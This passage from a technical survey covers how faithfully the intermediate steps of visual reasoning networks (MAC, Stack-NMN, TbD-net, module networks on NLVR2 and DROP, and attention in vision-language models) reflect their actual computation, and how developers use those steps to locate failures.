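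Photographs don't come with correct programs, so Hu and colleagues took the expert layouts from a grammatical parser. The layouts made almost no difference on two collections of questions about photographs, where Stack-NMN scored 66.0% and 64.0% with them and 65.5% and 64.1% without them. Hu and colleagues noted that such questions depend more on recognising objects than on combining steps. *A Neurosymbolic Agent System for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2025) still lists the need for layout supervision as a weakness of module networks. It counts VisProg and ViperGPT, which get their layouts from a language model, among the successors to these networks.

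### One step of MAC

MAC repeats a single cell, which has a control unit, a read unit and a write unit. It has no modules to choose between, so it needs no layouts. Hudson and Manning modelled the cell's design on a computer, which keeps its instructions separate from its data. *On transfer learning using a MAC model variant* (Marois, Jayram and colleagues, 2018) gives the equations for all three units. In the table below, wₛ is the list of numbers for a word, k is the list for an image region, qᵢ is a version of the question computed for step i, and a semicolon joins two lists end to end. Each W and b is again a different set of learned numbers.

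| Unit | Equation | Shown to the viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Control | gᵢ = W[cᵢ₋₁ ; qᵢ] + b | no |
| Control | word weights = softmax(W(gᵢ ⊙ wₛ) + b) | yes |
| Control | cᵢ = average of the words, using these weights | no |
| Read | I = (Wmᵢ₋₁ + b) ⊙ (Wk + b) | no |
| Read | I′ = W[I ; k] + b | no |
| Read | region weights = softmax(W(cᵢ ⊙ I′) + b) | yes |
| Read | rᵢ = average of the regions, using these weights | no |
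| Write | mᵢ = W[rᵢ ; mᵢ₋₁] + b | no |

The control unit works much like Stack-NMN's controller and outputs cᵢ, which represents the current instruction. The read unit first compares each region with the previous step's memory, mᵢ₋₁, so that the network can find, for example, a sphere to the left of something it has already found. The read unit then adds the region's own features back in so that the network can also find objects unrelated to the previous step. Finally, it compares the result with cᵢ to get the region weights.

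Small changes to these equations can affect how readable the maps are. In *Compositional Attention Networks for Interpretability in Natural Language Question Answering*, Selvakumar, Ramamoorthy and colleagues (2018) adapted MAC to answer questions about short stories. In one example, a version that did not add the story back in correctly answered what Daniel was carrying, but they wrote of its attention weights that "how the answer is extracted is relatively opaque".

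The write unit combines what the network has just retrieved with the old memory. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that after one step the memory still holds the average grayness and roundness of the gray block, (0.75, 0.15). At the second step, the region weights are 0.91 for the sphere and 0.045 for each of the other regions, so the network retrieves the pair (0.145, 0.91). The first number in the new memory might then be:

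0.4 × 0.145 + 0.7 × 0.91 − 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.62

This number mixes the grayness and roundness of the sphere with those of the block, and no ordinary word describes what it measures. After twelve steps, each of the memory's 512 numbers is a mixture of such mixtures. Training doesn't give these numbers meanings, because it scores only the final answer. The equations don't determine what each number represents either, because every later stage multiplies the memory by learned numbers before using it. A programmer could scramble the memory in any reversible way, adjust the later multipliers to compensate, and get exactly the same maps and answers.

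Marois and colleagues trained MAC on pictures in which cubes could be gray but cylinders could not. When they showed it a gray cylinder and asked for the object's shape, it answered "cube", even though the region weights were on the right object and the word weights emphasised "gray". They suggested that the network had not learned to separate shape from colour. A viewer who saw only the maps would have had no reason to expect a wrong answer.

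The memory gate, an optional addition to the write unit, would make the maps even harder to interpret. It blends the old memory with the new one in proportions that depend on the current instruction, and it can leave the old memory unchanged. In that case, the display would still include a map for that step, even though the map had no effect. Hudson and Manning found that the gate raised validation accuracy from 98.9% to 99.4%, but they left it out of the standard version.

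A simpler version of MAC's write unit stores the retrieved average as the memory, without mixing in anything from earlier steps. The memory then always describes the regions that are bright on the current map. With this version, accuracy on CLEVR fell only to 98.2%, so most of MAC's success there does not depend on the mixing that makes its memory so hard to interpret.

### Masks as the input to the next step

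In *Transparency by Design* (2018), Mascharka, Tran and colleagues aimed to build a module network whose displayed maps are what the next module receives. Their network, TbD-net, reuses the list of operations and the method for turning questions into layouts from Johnson's 2017 network. The modules in Johnson's network exchange large blocks of image features, which are about as hard to interpret as MAC's memory. Mascharka and colleagues redesigned the modules so that those that locate objects pass on only an attention mask, with one number between 0 and 1 for each region.

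The next module multiplies the image features by this mask. Where the mask is 0, the features become 0 and the module can't use them. If a mask is bright only on the gray block, a viewer knows that the next module worked mainly from the block. Mascharka and colleagues argued that a network can learn to ignore a map if using it is optional, as in N2NMN. They also avoided softmax for the masks, so that two cars in a picture can each have a weight of 1 instead of splitting a total weight of 1 between them.

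Even in this design, some modules use only part of the mask. The Same module, which finds objects that share a property with a given object, takes that object's features from the brightest point of the mask. If the mask has two bright patches, the viewer sees both, but the module compares everything with the brighter one. It uses the rest of the mask mainly to exclude the original object from its results.

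The last steps of the process produce no attention map. The Query module, which identifies an object's colour or shape and also counts objects, outputs a block of features, as does the Compare module. Mascharka and colleagues did not consider this a problem, since no part of an image corresponds to an idea like "what shape". However, a viewer can check which object the network selected but not how it identified the object's shape.

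When Mascharka and colleagues trained TbD-net on pictures with the same restrictions on colour, they found the same confusion that Marois and colleagues found in MAC. TbD-net correctly identified shapes with a probability of 0.90 in familiar colours but only 0.22 in unfamiliar ones. The fault was visible when the network had to find cubes, because the mask missed a cyan cube and partly highlighted a brown cylinder. If the question had asked for the shape of the cyan object, Query would have identified the shape without producing a mask to inspect.

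Mascharka and colleagues also checked the masks against the known contents of 1,000 pictures, using 10,000 questions to test whether the centre of each bright area fell on the right object. Recall was 0.86 in their first version, but precision was only 0.41, because the masks had faint patches on the empty background. The patches did not harm accuracy, since later modules had learned to ignore them, but they could confuse a viewer. Adding a small penalty for unnecessary brightness raised recall to 0.92 and precision to 0.90. Refining the grid from 14 × 14 to 28 × 28 regions raised recall to 0.99 and precision to 0.98.

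### A test of gradient heat maps

Modules that exchange blocks of features don't produce a map, so researchers have often computed one afterwards from gradients, as Grad-CAM does. Mascharka and colleagues tested this with a module network that had to find a brown cylinder and then report its colour. The gradient heat map for the "find" step did not reliably highlight the cylinder. When they replaced the later module so that the network reported the cylinder's size instead, the heat map for the "find" step changed, even though the step itself was the same.

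A gradient measures how much the final answer's score would change if a module's output changed slightly, so it depends on every later module. Suppose a module outputs 0.9 for some region. If the next module multiplies this by 2 to get the score of the answer, the gradient is 2. If the next module multiplies it by 0.1 instead, the gradient is 0.1, even though the first module's output is still 0.9.

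Mascharka and colleagues show only one picture, so their test does not measure how often such heat maps mislead. But any method that works backwards from the answer depends on the later modules. Its heat map may still be a fair estimate of which regions mattered to the answer, but it does not show what an earlier module found, which someone would need to know to check the steps one at a time.

### Accuracy and interpretability

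People rated Stack-NMN's steps as clearer than MAC's, but MAC was more accurate. Hu and colleagues wrote that this matched the intuition that "there may be an accuracy-explainability tradeoff". The table shows the CLEVR accuracies the networks' developers reported in 2017 and 2018, along with what each network passes from step to step.

| Network | Passes between steps | Accuracy with layout supervision | Accuracy without it |
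|---|---|---|---|
| N2NMN | attention maps | 83.7% | 69.0% |
| Johnson's 2017 network | blocks of features | 96.9% | did not learn |
| Stack-NMN | attention maps | 96.5% | 93.0% |
| TbD-net | attention masks | 99.1% | not possible |
| MAC | memory of 512 numbers | not used | 98.9% |

TbD-net is a counterexample to a trade-off between readability and accuracy, since it has the most readable intermediate steps and the highest accuracy. Its closest comparison is Johnson's network, which uses the same operations and the same method for choosing layouts. TbD-net, which has readable masks, is 2.2 points more accurate. The masks may not be the cause, because Mascharka and colleagues also redesigned the modules in other ways and used a finer grid, but the masks clearly did not prevent high accuracy. They also helped improve the network, because Mascharka and colleagues saw from them that the grid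 was too coarse to separate objects that stood close together. The penalty that cleaned up the masks lowered accuracy slightly, from 98.7% to 98.5%.

The comparison between TbD-net and MAC is less fair, because Mascharka and colleagues trained TbD-net on correct programs, while MAC learned from answers alone. Among networks that learned only from answers, MAC was 5.9 points more accurate than Stack-NMN. Stack-NMN reached 96.5% when it had layouts to learn from, so the same modules and maps can support at least that accuracy, and 3.5 points of the gap reflect how hard it is to discover good layouts. The remaining 2.4 points might be due to the readable design.

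Differences of this size are hard to interpret because two implementations of the same network can differ by at least as much. Marois and colleagues reached 96.2% with their version of MAC, 2.7 points below the original, though they trained it on only 90% of the training data. Pahuja and colleagues reached 91.4% with their version of Stack-NMN.

Changes within a single network are better evidence, since everything else stays the same. Hudson and Manning removed the word weights, one of the two things a viewer can see, from MAC's control unit and gave each step the whole question instead. Accuracy fell from 98.9% to 80.7%. They argue that the weights help because they leave each step with only a few words to deal with.

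Pahuja and colleagues replaced Stack-NMN's hand-designed modules with generic ones that learn their own arithmetic. Their best version with learned modules reached 90.5% accuracy, about a point below their version with the hand-designed ones. Some of the learned modules would also be hard to name. Two of the six that produce attention maps simplified to formulas that depend only on the words of the question, not on the image or the incoming map.

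Barbiero (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, argues more generally that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". He derives constraints for interpretable models and proposes either adding them to the training objective or building them into the model's structure. Mascharka and colleagues had done both, by penalising background brightness during training and by using modules that exchange only masks. The CLEVR results support Barbiero to the extent that they show a readable design need not be less accurate. They also suggest that such a design can require more detailed training data, since TbD-net needed a correct program for every training question. These programs can be generated automatically for computer-generated scenes, but someone would have to write them for real photographs.

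Readable designs may also be harder to extend to new tasks. *Reasoning in Computer Vision* (2025), a survey, describes modular systems as explainable but says their robustness and scalability remain a problem. One remedy it mentions is softening the boundaries between modules. Stack-NMN already does this by averaging its modules, so its display can show one module when the answer depends on several.

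## Whether maps and modules show the actual computation

A module network can run the layout it displays while its modules do something other than what their names describe. Subramanian and colleagues tested for this on NLVR2, a dataset where the task is to decide whether a sentence about a pair of photographs is true. An object detector proposed 36 boxes in each photograph, and every module gave each box a probability of belonging to that module's output. They supplied the correct layout for every sentence and the correct words for every module, so a badly chosen layout could not cause a wrong output.

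### A right answer from the wrong boxes

To judge "All the dogs are black", the network counts the dogs, counts the black dogs and checks whether the two numbers are equal. In the picture of two dogs, only one of them black, the find module missed a dog. According to Subramanian and colleagues, it had taken over the work of the next module, filter, and was in effect looking for black dogs. The table compares the correct outputs with those that would follow if find returned only the black dog and every later module worked correctly.

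| Step | Correct output | If find returns only the black dog |
|---|---|---|
| Find dogs | 2 boxes | 1 box |
| Filter black | 1 box | 1 box |
| Are the counts equal? | no, so "false" | yes, so "true" |

The network answered "false", so at least one later module must also have failed, and the filter module's output was indeed wrong. Anyone who trusted the boxes would misunderstand how the network reached its answer, and the correct answer would give them no reason to suspect this.

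### Why modules drift from their names

A training signal of only "true" or "false" contains very little information about which boxes the `find` module should have returned. Subramanian and colleagues traced the drift to three features of a network's design.

One problem is a count module that is too flexible. The Layer-count module multiplies each box's visual features by its probability, adds up the results and passes the total through further layers. Because it receives the visual features, it can learn to pick out the black dogs without relying much on find and filter. In one picture, find gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but count still produced the correct answer, three.

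Their Sum-count module only adds up the probabilities, so if the total is wrong, training has to correct the find and filter modules. But it counts an object twice if two boxes overlap, and 20 boxes with a probability of 5% each add up to one object that isn't there. Graph-count is a compromise that learns to discount overlapping and unlikely boxes. It has fewer than 300 learned numbers and no access to the visual features.

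Modules also depart from their intended functions when the words they receive carry information about the rest of the sentence. Modern language models represent each word as a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. In one example, the "find" module received the word "llamas" but selected none of the llamas in the picture, presumably because the list also reflected the word "eating" and these llamas were not eating. Subramanian and colleagues addressed this by blanking out the words a module was not supposed to use before the network encoded the sentence.

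The remaining cause is a missing module, studied in a second network that answers questions about passages from a collection called DROP. To find the longest touchdown in a report on an American football game, the network should find all the touchdowns and then pick the longest. Without a module for picking the longest, the find module has to do both jobs. A network trained without such modules left a two-yard run out of its list of touchdown runs.

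### Measuring the drift

For the photographs, Subramanian and colleagues averaged the F1 scores of 536 annotated examples. A module's box counted as correct if its overlap with an annotator's box was more than half of the total area the two covered.

For the passages, annotators marked the correct stretches of text in 215 questions. Each module spreads a total probability of 1 over the words of the passage, and its score is a cross-entropy:

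I = −Σᵢ log(total probability on the words of stretch i)

A lower score is better. For example, if a passage mentions two touchdowns and the find module puts a probability of 0.5 on each, its score is 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.39. If it puts 0.98 on one and 0.02 on the other, its score is 0.02 + 3.91 = 3.93. Even a perfect module can't score zero when there is more than one correct stretch of text, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing versions of the same network.

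The results for photographs were as follows. LXMERT, the model on which Subramanian and colleagues built their network, has no modules to score.

| Network | Accuracy | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, without modules | 71.7% | – |
| Layer-count | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Sum-count | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Graph-count, other words blanked out | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Graph-count, modules trained on labelled boxes | 69.6% | 0.36 |
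| Graph-count, both remedies | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The highest possible score was 0.89, because the detector did not always propose a box that matched the annotators' box. The most accurate module network therefore had an almost meaningless display, and the best fix raised the score to about half of that maximum but lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. To train the modules on labelled boxes, Subramanian and colleagues used simple questions from another collection, such as "Are there any red cars?", whose correct boxes were already known.

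The exact scores depend on the averaging method. Pooling all the boxes before calculating F1 gives 0.38 for the best network, and ignoring near misses when calculating precision gives 0.62. But Layer-count came last and the network with both remedies came first under every method tried, so the ranking of the best and worst designs is more reliable than any single score.

Average scores also hide large differences between objects. The find module scored 0.71 for dogs, which are common in NLVR2, but 0.22 for rolls of toilet paper and 0.05 for safety pins. Some of this difference comes from the measurement, since it is hard to draw boxes around small objects, grass or water. Still, a user who checked the module on a few pictures of dogs would greatly overestimate how well it works.

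On DROP, a network trained with correct layouts for some questions had a cross-entropy of 11.2. Supervising module outputs as well reduced this to 6.5, and the network's answer score rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. The extra supervision covered only the modules that look up numbers and dates, using labels from simple rules, but the find and filter modules also improved. Removing the sorting and comparison modules worsened the cross-entropy from 6.5 to 8.4.

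Subramanian and colleagues also tested a module that skips all the reasoning steps and extracts an answer from the passage. In a network trained without correct layouts, removing this module improved the cross-entropy from 9.5 to 6.9 but lowered the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8. The module helped with questions the other modules could not handle, but whenever the network used it, the other modules learned nothing from that question.

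### Whether faithful modules generalise better

In Subramanian and colleagues' tests on photographs, networks whose modules did their stated jobs more faithfully were no better at handling new combinations of modules, and the least faithful network tended to do best. The tests used layouts longer than those in training, layouts with more filters, and a pair of modules that had never appeared together.

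They found the opposite on DROP. They trained the network on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested it on questions about minimums and "less than". Supervising the module outputs raised its score from 32.3 to 78.3.

The gain on DROP might be due to the extra information that the supervision gave the network, and not to faithfulness in general. Finding the smallest number and finding the largest both depend on first looking up the right numbers, which the supervised modules learned to do. In the tests with photographs, the flexible count module could use visual features to make up for mistakes by earlier modules, which would help it with unfamiliar layouts. Good performance on new questions is therefore poor evidence that a network's modules are faithful.

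### Better results on synthetic scenes

Modules seem to perform their intended steps more reliably in computer-drawn scenes. Mascharka and colleagues' masks reached a precision of 0.98 on CLEVR. *CLEVR-Ref+* (2019) reports a similar result for a network that has to mark the objects matching a description, such as a sphere to the left of a cube. Its modules pass on blocks of features rather than maps, but the last module turns a block into a picture with objects marked. Attaching this module to each earlier step produced a picture of that step's result, and these pictures overlapped closely with the correct objects.

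Even there, according to the review *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021), one module prepared the image for later modules instead of doing its intended job. The review also describes a trade-off in Subramanian and colleagues' remedies, since simpler modules have less capacity to learn and supervised modules need more annotation.

The contrast with NLVR2 means that good results on CLEVR are weak evidence about the same kind of display on real pictures. It does not isolate the effect of photographs, because Mascharka and colleagues also used different modules, had a correct program for every training question, and tested only simple operations such as finding metal objects.

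### The dispute over attention weights

The best-known argument about whether attention maps explain a network's answers was about models that process text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) objected to the common practice of highlighting the words with the most attention as if they were responsible for the prediction. If those words were responsible, the attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and moving the weight to different words should change the prediction.

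Jain and Wallace tested this mainly on networks with three parts. An encoder reads the text in both directions and turns each word into a list of numbers, an attention mechanism computes a weighted average of these lists, and a final layer predicts the answer from the average. One such network gave a hostile film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, with most of its attention on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the network fixed, searched for a very different set of attention weights that would give the same prediction, and found one that emphasised "was". Shuffling the original attention weights at random changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006.

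They found such alternatives for many texts, but not all. When a network had predicted diabetes from a patient's records, changing the weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words in the records were decisive.

Jain and Wallace also compared each word's attention weight with its gradient. They used a rank correlation, where 1 means both measures put the words in the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was about 0.4 for sentences from film reviews and about 0.1 for messages about hockey and baseball. With a simpler encoder that processed each word separately, the correlations rose to about 0.7 and 0.65.

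The encoder is a likely reason for the difference. Suppose each word's list contains a single number for how negative the review is. The numbers below are invented.

| Word | Encoder that mixes words | Encoder that keeps words separate |
|---|---|---|
| "waste" | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| "was" | 0.88 | 0.10 |

If the encoder mixes words, the list for "was" contains most of what the network learned from "waste", so moving all of the weight from "waste" to "was" changes the average only from 0.90 to 0.88. With the encoder that doesn't mix words, the average falls to 0.10. Mixed word representations also caused Subramanian and colleagues' find module to miss the llamas. In both cases, a list of numbers labeled with one word contains information from several.

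### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted that the correlations were weak but did not accept the argument from alternative weights. A network computes its attention weights with parts that are trained together with the rest of the network, whereas Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights by hand, separately for each text. They had not shown that any trained network would produce the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. Alternatives are easy to find when a network reduces a review of 179 words to a single number, because many different weighted averages lead to that number.

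They first checked whether the networks needed attention. On a collection of news articles, a network that gave every word equal weight scored 0.960, compared with 0.964 for one that learned its weights. One can learn little about attention in general by changing the weights on such a task, so they dropped the two news collections from their later experiments.

Next they trained an adversary, a complete network that had to match the original's predictions with attention weights as different as possible. A single set of learned parameters had to work for every text, which addressed their own objection to Jain and Wallace. The adversary succeeded to a considerable extent. On film reviews, its F1 score was 0.906, about the same as the original's, and the difference between the two sets of attention weights averaged 0.41 on a scale with a maximum of 0.69. Its alternative weights were less extreme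 than those Jain and Wallace had found for individual texts.

Finally, they tested whether the weights contained useful information about words. They gave the weights to a simpler network that saw each word without its context, and trained it to make the same predictions.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.888 |
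| Original attention network | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the most helpful, so they were not arbitrary. The adversary's weights were less helpful than equal weights on film reviews, but as helpful as the original weights on a task about anemia.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) changed the attention weights in trained text classifiers. They found that attention "noisily predicts" how important a part of the input is, but gradient-based rankings sometimes predict it better.

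The two sides were partly answering different questions. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that attention often highlights words that are informative about the answer, which is enough for a plausible explanation. Jain and Wallace doubted that attention is faithful, and the trained adversary supports that doubt by showing that networks with the same behaviour can have quite different maps. Even Wiegreffe and Pinter thought this should make researchers hesitate before treating attention as the one faithful account of a prediction.

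### Maps that the next step has to use

The modules in TbD-net have to use the masks they receive, but this doesn't guarantee that the masks are informative. The networks in the dispute over text also had to use their weights, since the final layer received only the weighted average. Those weights could still be uninformative, because it made little difference which words the network averaged.

How informative a compulsory map is therefore depends on what the network stores at each position. In TbD-net, masking out a region matters much more if its features describe mainly that region than if they also describe the rest of the picture. TbD-net gets its features from a convolutional network, which computes them from a region and its surroundings, so they should behave more like words encoded separately than like words encoded together. Jain and Wallace likewise thought that carefully designed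 convolutional networks might have more meaningful attention.

Stack-NMN's image maps can be fairly trustworthy, but the words it highlights are less so. Its controller averages lists of numbers that represent the words, and each word's list also reflects the words around it. A highlight on "block" might therefore give the module "small gray block".

### Attention in current vision-language models

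*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the dispute mostly concerned simple text classifiers with a single attention mechanism. The vision-language models of 2026 have dozens of layers, each with many attention heads, and every head computes its own map. Anyone who wants to see a single attention map has to choose some heads or average them.

*AnswerMap* (2026) tests such maps on Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model with 36 layers. In one test, the model answered each question again with the eighth of the picture that got the most attention covered up. For correctly answered questions about text in photographs, this changed 19% of the answers, compared with 8% when a random eighth was covered. For questions about objects and their relations, it changed 3%, no more than covering a random part did. These figures are for the layer whose attention worked best.

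A map that the researchers computed separately did better on the same tests. They cut the picture into eight rows and eight columns, showed the model each strip alone and asked whether it contained the thing in question. They multiplied each row's probability of "yes" by each column's, so a cell in a row with 0.9 and a column with 0.8 gets 0.72. Covering the eighth of the picture where this map was brightest changed 53% of the answers about text. The map is a later explanation, not a record of the computation, but its success shows that many of the answers did depend on a particular region, which the attention map failed to pick out.

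*AnswerMap* attributes the failure to attention sinks, which are places that receive heavy attention whatever the question is. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examines ten models for image patches outside the object in question that receive more than 100 times the attention they would get if it were spread evenly. It finds that these patches attract attention because the numbers the model uses for matching resemble those of a sink in the text. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) finds too much attention along the image border in four other models. A viewer might mistake a bright patch in a corner for a sign that the model had found something there.

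Some individual heads have a clear role. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) tested a model that had to read a letter from one panel of a picture. The researchers blocked nearly all of the model's access to the image as it answered, except through 32 heads identified by experiment. The model still gave the expected letter in 95.1% of cases, compared with 4.8% with 32 random heads. When the identified heads received the contents of a different picture, the model usually gave the letter from the same panel of that picture.

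Yet when the researchers blocked only those 32 heads, the model still gave the expected letter in 88.2% of cases. The heads were enough to read the letter but were rarely necessary, just as either of the two spheres is enough to justify the answer "yes". *AnswerMap* cites a study by Song and colleagues that similarly found that often no single image region the model attended to was necessary for the answer.

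Other tasks seem to have less redundancy. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) identified a small group of heads that direct attention to the described object. In its examples, disabling the top 20 heads removed most of the attention on the object, and the model drew its box in the wrong place.

A bright patch on a map can also affect the output without containing what a viewer sees there, because a vision-language model's image encoder mixes information from different parts of the picture before the model starts to answer. *Where To Look?* (2026) damaged the input and restored individual patches inside the encoder to measure their effect on the output. Some patches had a strong effect, but they did not consistently lie on the object in question. The dispute over text involves a similar mixing of information in word representations.

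Attention is part of these models' computation, but an average attention map is a poor guide to which parts mattered. It is an even poorer guide to whether the answer is right, since *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) found almost no correlation between correctness and how concentrated a model's attention was.

### What a design can guarantee

The argument for auditing requires that the displayed steps help produce the answer (premise 1) and that each step does what its label says (premise 2). A designer can largely ensure premise 1 by removing every other route to the answer, as Mascharka and colleagues did for the steps that locate objects. Adding a readable component while leaving other routes open does not ensure it. In *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026) gave a language model a separate component that attends to the image before each piece of written reasoning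 and passes on the result. They also rewarded this component during training for attending to the same places as another strong model. But the language model still receives the whole image, so it does not have to rely on the component.

Premise 2 is harder to establish. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) explains why with the example of a self-driving car. The car follows a fixed rule to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and a neural network learns to detect both from the correct decisions alone. The network may learn to report a red light whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian. The car then makes every decision correctly, but when it stops for a pedestrian, its explanation is that the light is red. If someone adds a rule that the car may proceed in an emergency when no pedestrians are on the road, the car may hit a pedestrian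 whom the network has reported as a red light.

Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut. The rule is readable and the car follows it, so premise 1 holds. But several meanings of "red light" fit the training data equally well. They conclude that changing the architecture alone cannot solve this problem, because the problem also depends on the rules, the training data and the training objective.

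Module networks have the same ambiguity. To check "There are two black dogs", a network finds the dogs, filters out those that aren't black and counts the rest. The count is the same if the find module returns only black dogs and the filter module removes nothing. Training on sentences like "All the dogs are black" should discourage this, because the network also has to count find's output before filtering. But this works only if there are enough such sentences and the count module can't correct find's mistakes. A simple count module can't make those corrections, but the ambiguity remains, which is consistent with the modest faithfulness of 0.28 that Subramanian and colleagues measured with Sum-count.

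Labeling the intermediate steps addresses the ambiguity directly, and it improved module outputs on both NLVR2 and DROP. *CAMAL* (2026) found a similar result for attention in networks trained to attend to the outlines of the relevant objects. Removing the regions with the most attention lowered these networks' confidence more sharply than in networks without this training, and adding those regions back raised it more.

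Such labels are expensive for photographs, and they cover only the objects someone chose to label. A find module that works for dogs may fail for safety pins, so a developer who wants to rely on a module's name has to compare its outputs with annotations for the kinds of objects it will be used on.

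## Using intermediate outputs to locate a failure

To explain one wrong answer, a developer may only need to find the step that caused it, even if some modules are unfaithful. A step can look wrong without affecting the answer, so a careful developer also tests whether it had an effect.

1. Check that the layout fits the question. If the network ran the wrong operations, correct outputs will not save the answer.
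2. Go through the outputs in order, and judge each one by what the module received.
3. Stop at the first wrong output.
4. Replace it with the correct output and run the remaining steps again.
5. See whether the answer changes. If it is now right, that step explains the failure. If it is still wrong, a later step is also at fault, so continue from there.

### A planted error

The correct answer to the question about the gray block is "yes", because a red sphere stands to the block's left. Suppose the Find module highlights the sphere instead of the block. The numbers below, again invented, are the values for the sphere, the block and the floor.

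| Step | Output displayed | Output after the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Find | 0.90, 0.10, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.90, 0.00 (drawn by hand) |
| Transform | 0.03, 0.02, 0.00 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.00 |
| Answer | no | yes |

The layout is right for the question, but Find's map is bright on the sphere instead of the block. Transform's map is almost dark even though the sphere is to the left of the block. That is the correct output for the map Transform received, because nothing stands to the left of the sphere. The developer therefore corrects only Find's map. The answer changes to "yes", which places the fault in Find.

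The replacement step works only if a person can write down the correct output. That is easy for a map, a box or a number, but nobody could write out the 512 numbers that MAC's memory should contain. A hand-drawn map may also be cleaner than any map the network produced in training, and later modules may behave unexpectedly when given it. Trying several versions of the correct map reduces this risk.

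### Where the procedure misleads

A wrong map may not change the answer. If Find had highlighted the floor on the right, the sphere would still have been to the left of the highlighted region, and the answer would still have been "yes". Replacing the map would leave the answer unchanged, so the test would correctly rule out Find as the cause of an error, but only for this picture. If the sphere stood between the block and that patch of floor, the same mistake would produce a wrong answer.

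Two errors can also cancel out. In the earlier muffin example, eight muffins and two children gave four muffins per child. If the detector had returned twelve muffins and three children, the answer would still have been four. Correcting only the number of muffins would give 2.67, and correcting only the number of children would give six, so fixing either error alone would make the answer wrong.

Wrong programs often produce right answers. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *VDebugger*, checked 100 visual programs from each of four training sets by hand. Among the programs that gave the right answer, 13% were wrong for counting questions, 16% for GQA and 40% for NLVR2. The NLVR2 figure is probably higher because a program that only has to return "true" or "false" is often right by luck. For the same reason, a replacement that corrects a yes-or-no answer is weaker evidence than one that corrects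 a number.

The procedure is least reliable when an early module performs a later module's task, which can happen when the network is trained on final answers. Suppose a picture shows three dogs, two of them black, and the network must judge the statement "There are two black dogs". The find module returns only the black dogs, and the filter module passes on whatever it receives. The count module then counts one dog twice because two boxes overlap, so it returns three and the network wrongly answers "false".

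The first wrong output comes from `find`. When the developer replaces it with all three dogs, `filter` passes on all three, and the answer is still "false". The developer then replaces `filter`'s output with the two black dogs, and `count` again returns three. The developer has now recorded three faults, although repairing `count` alone would have corrected the answer. Retraining only `find` would make things worse, because `filter` would no longer receive only black dogs.

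### How developers have used it

Mascharka and colleagues used their masks to locate two faults in TbD-net, one of which was the coarse grid. For a question about an object in the narrow gap between a blue object and a large cyan cylinder, the mask covered the gap only roughly, and the network misidentified the object as a sphere. With the finer grid, it correctly identified the object as a cylinder.

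The network's other fault was trouble with combinations of shape and colour that were missing from its training. The module for brown objects still found a brown cylinder, one such combination, so the fault lay in the modules for shapes, not those for colours. Further training on 3,000 pictures with these combinations raised accuracy on such pictures from 75.4% to 96.3%.

Visual programs are easier to inspect because their steps pass on boxes, numbers and short answers. Gupta and Kembhavi read VisProg's records for about 100 samples from each of four tasks and sorted the failures by source. On GQA, the most common source was a wrong program, at 16% of samples. VisProg answered about half of the GQA questions correctly, so wrong programs caused roughly a third of its errors if the sample was typical.

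On NLVR2, the module that answers simple questions about a single picture was the leading source of errors. Gupta and Kembhavi estimated that a better module could improve performance by up to 24%. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the new module would make none of the old one's mistakes and that no later step would then fail.

They also used the records to reword instructions that had failed. For example, the detector did better with "kitchen appliance" than with "item", and they had to ask GPT-3 for the "most recent CEO of IBM" rather than the "CEO of IBM". Rewording raised the F1 score for naming people and objects in pictures from 63.7 to 75.7, and the share of correct image edits from 59.8% to 66.4%, or about seven more edits out of 107. No comparison group reworded the instructions without seeing the records, so part of the gain may come from having a second try.

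### When the main source of error changes

In *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeated this analysis on VisProg with 100 examples from each of three datasets, including GQA and NLVR2. They found that very few programs were wrong and that most failures came from the vision models the programs called.

The most likely reason for the change is that DeepSeek-V3, a much newer language model, wrote the programs instead of GPT-3. Wu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they used ViperGPT with small versions of CodeLlama, an open model for writing code, program errors made up 49% to 62% of errors, depending on the dataset. The three teams also used different vision models and may have distinguished program errors from vision errors differently. Still, a breakdown of errors clearly applies only to the combination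 of models tested, and it can go out of date when a developer replaces any of them.

Even when most failures trace back to the vision models, newer ones may not fix them. Wan and colleagues raised accuracy on GQA from 51.0% to 56.3% by replacing the model that answers questions about parts of the picture. With a newer version of that model and a newer detector, accuracy was 56.2%.

In one of the paper's examples, a single wrong value decided the answer. The question was whether a photograph showed a laptop or a chair made of plastic. The program located both objects and queried a vision model about each. The laptop was plastic, but the model gave "no" a probability of 0.69 and "yes" 0.30, so the final answer was "no". A developer could find this step in the record, change the value to "yes" and see the answer change.

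Wan and colleagues wanted to repair such steps without anyone having to find them. Their method passes on the probabilities of the answers at each step, where VisProg passes on only the likeliest answer. The final answer is "no" only if both objects get a "no", so:

P(yes) = 1 − P(no for the laptop) × P(no for the chair)

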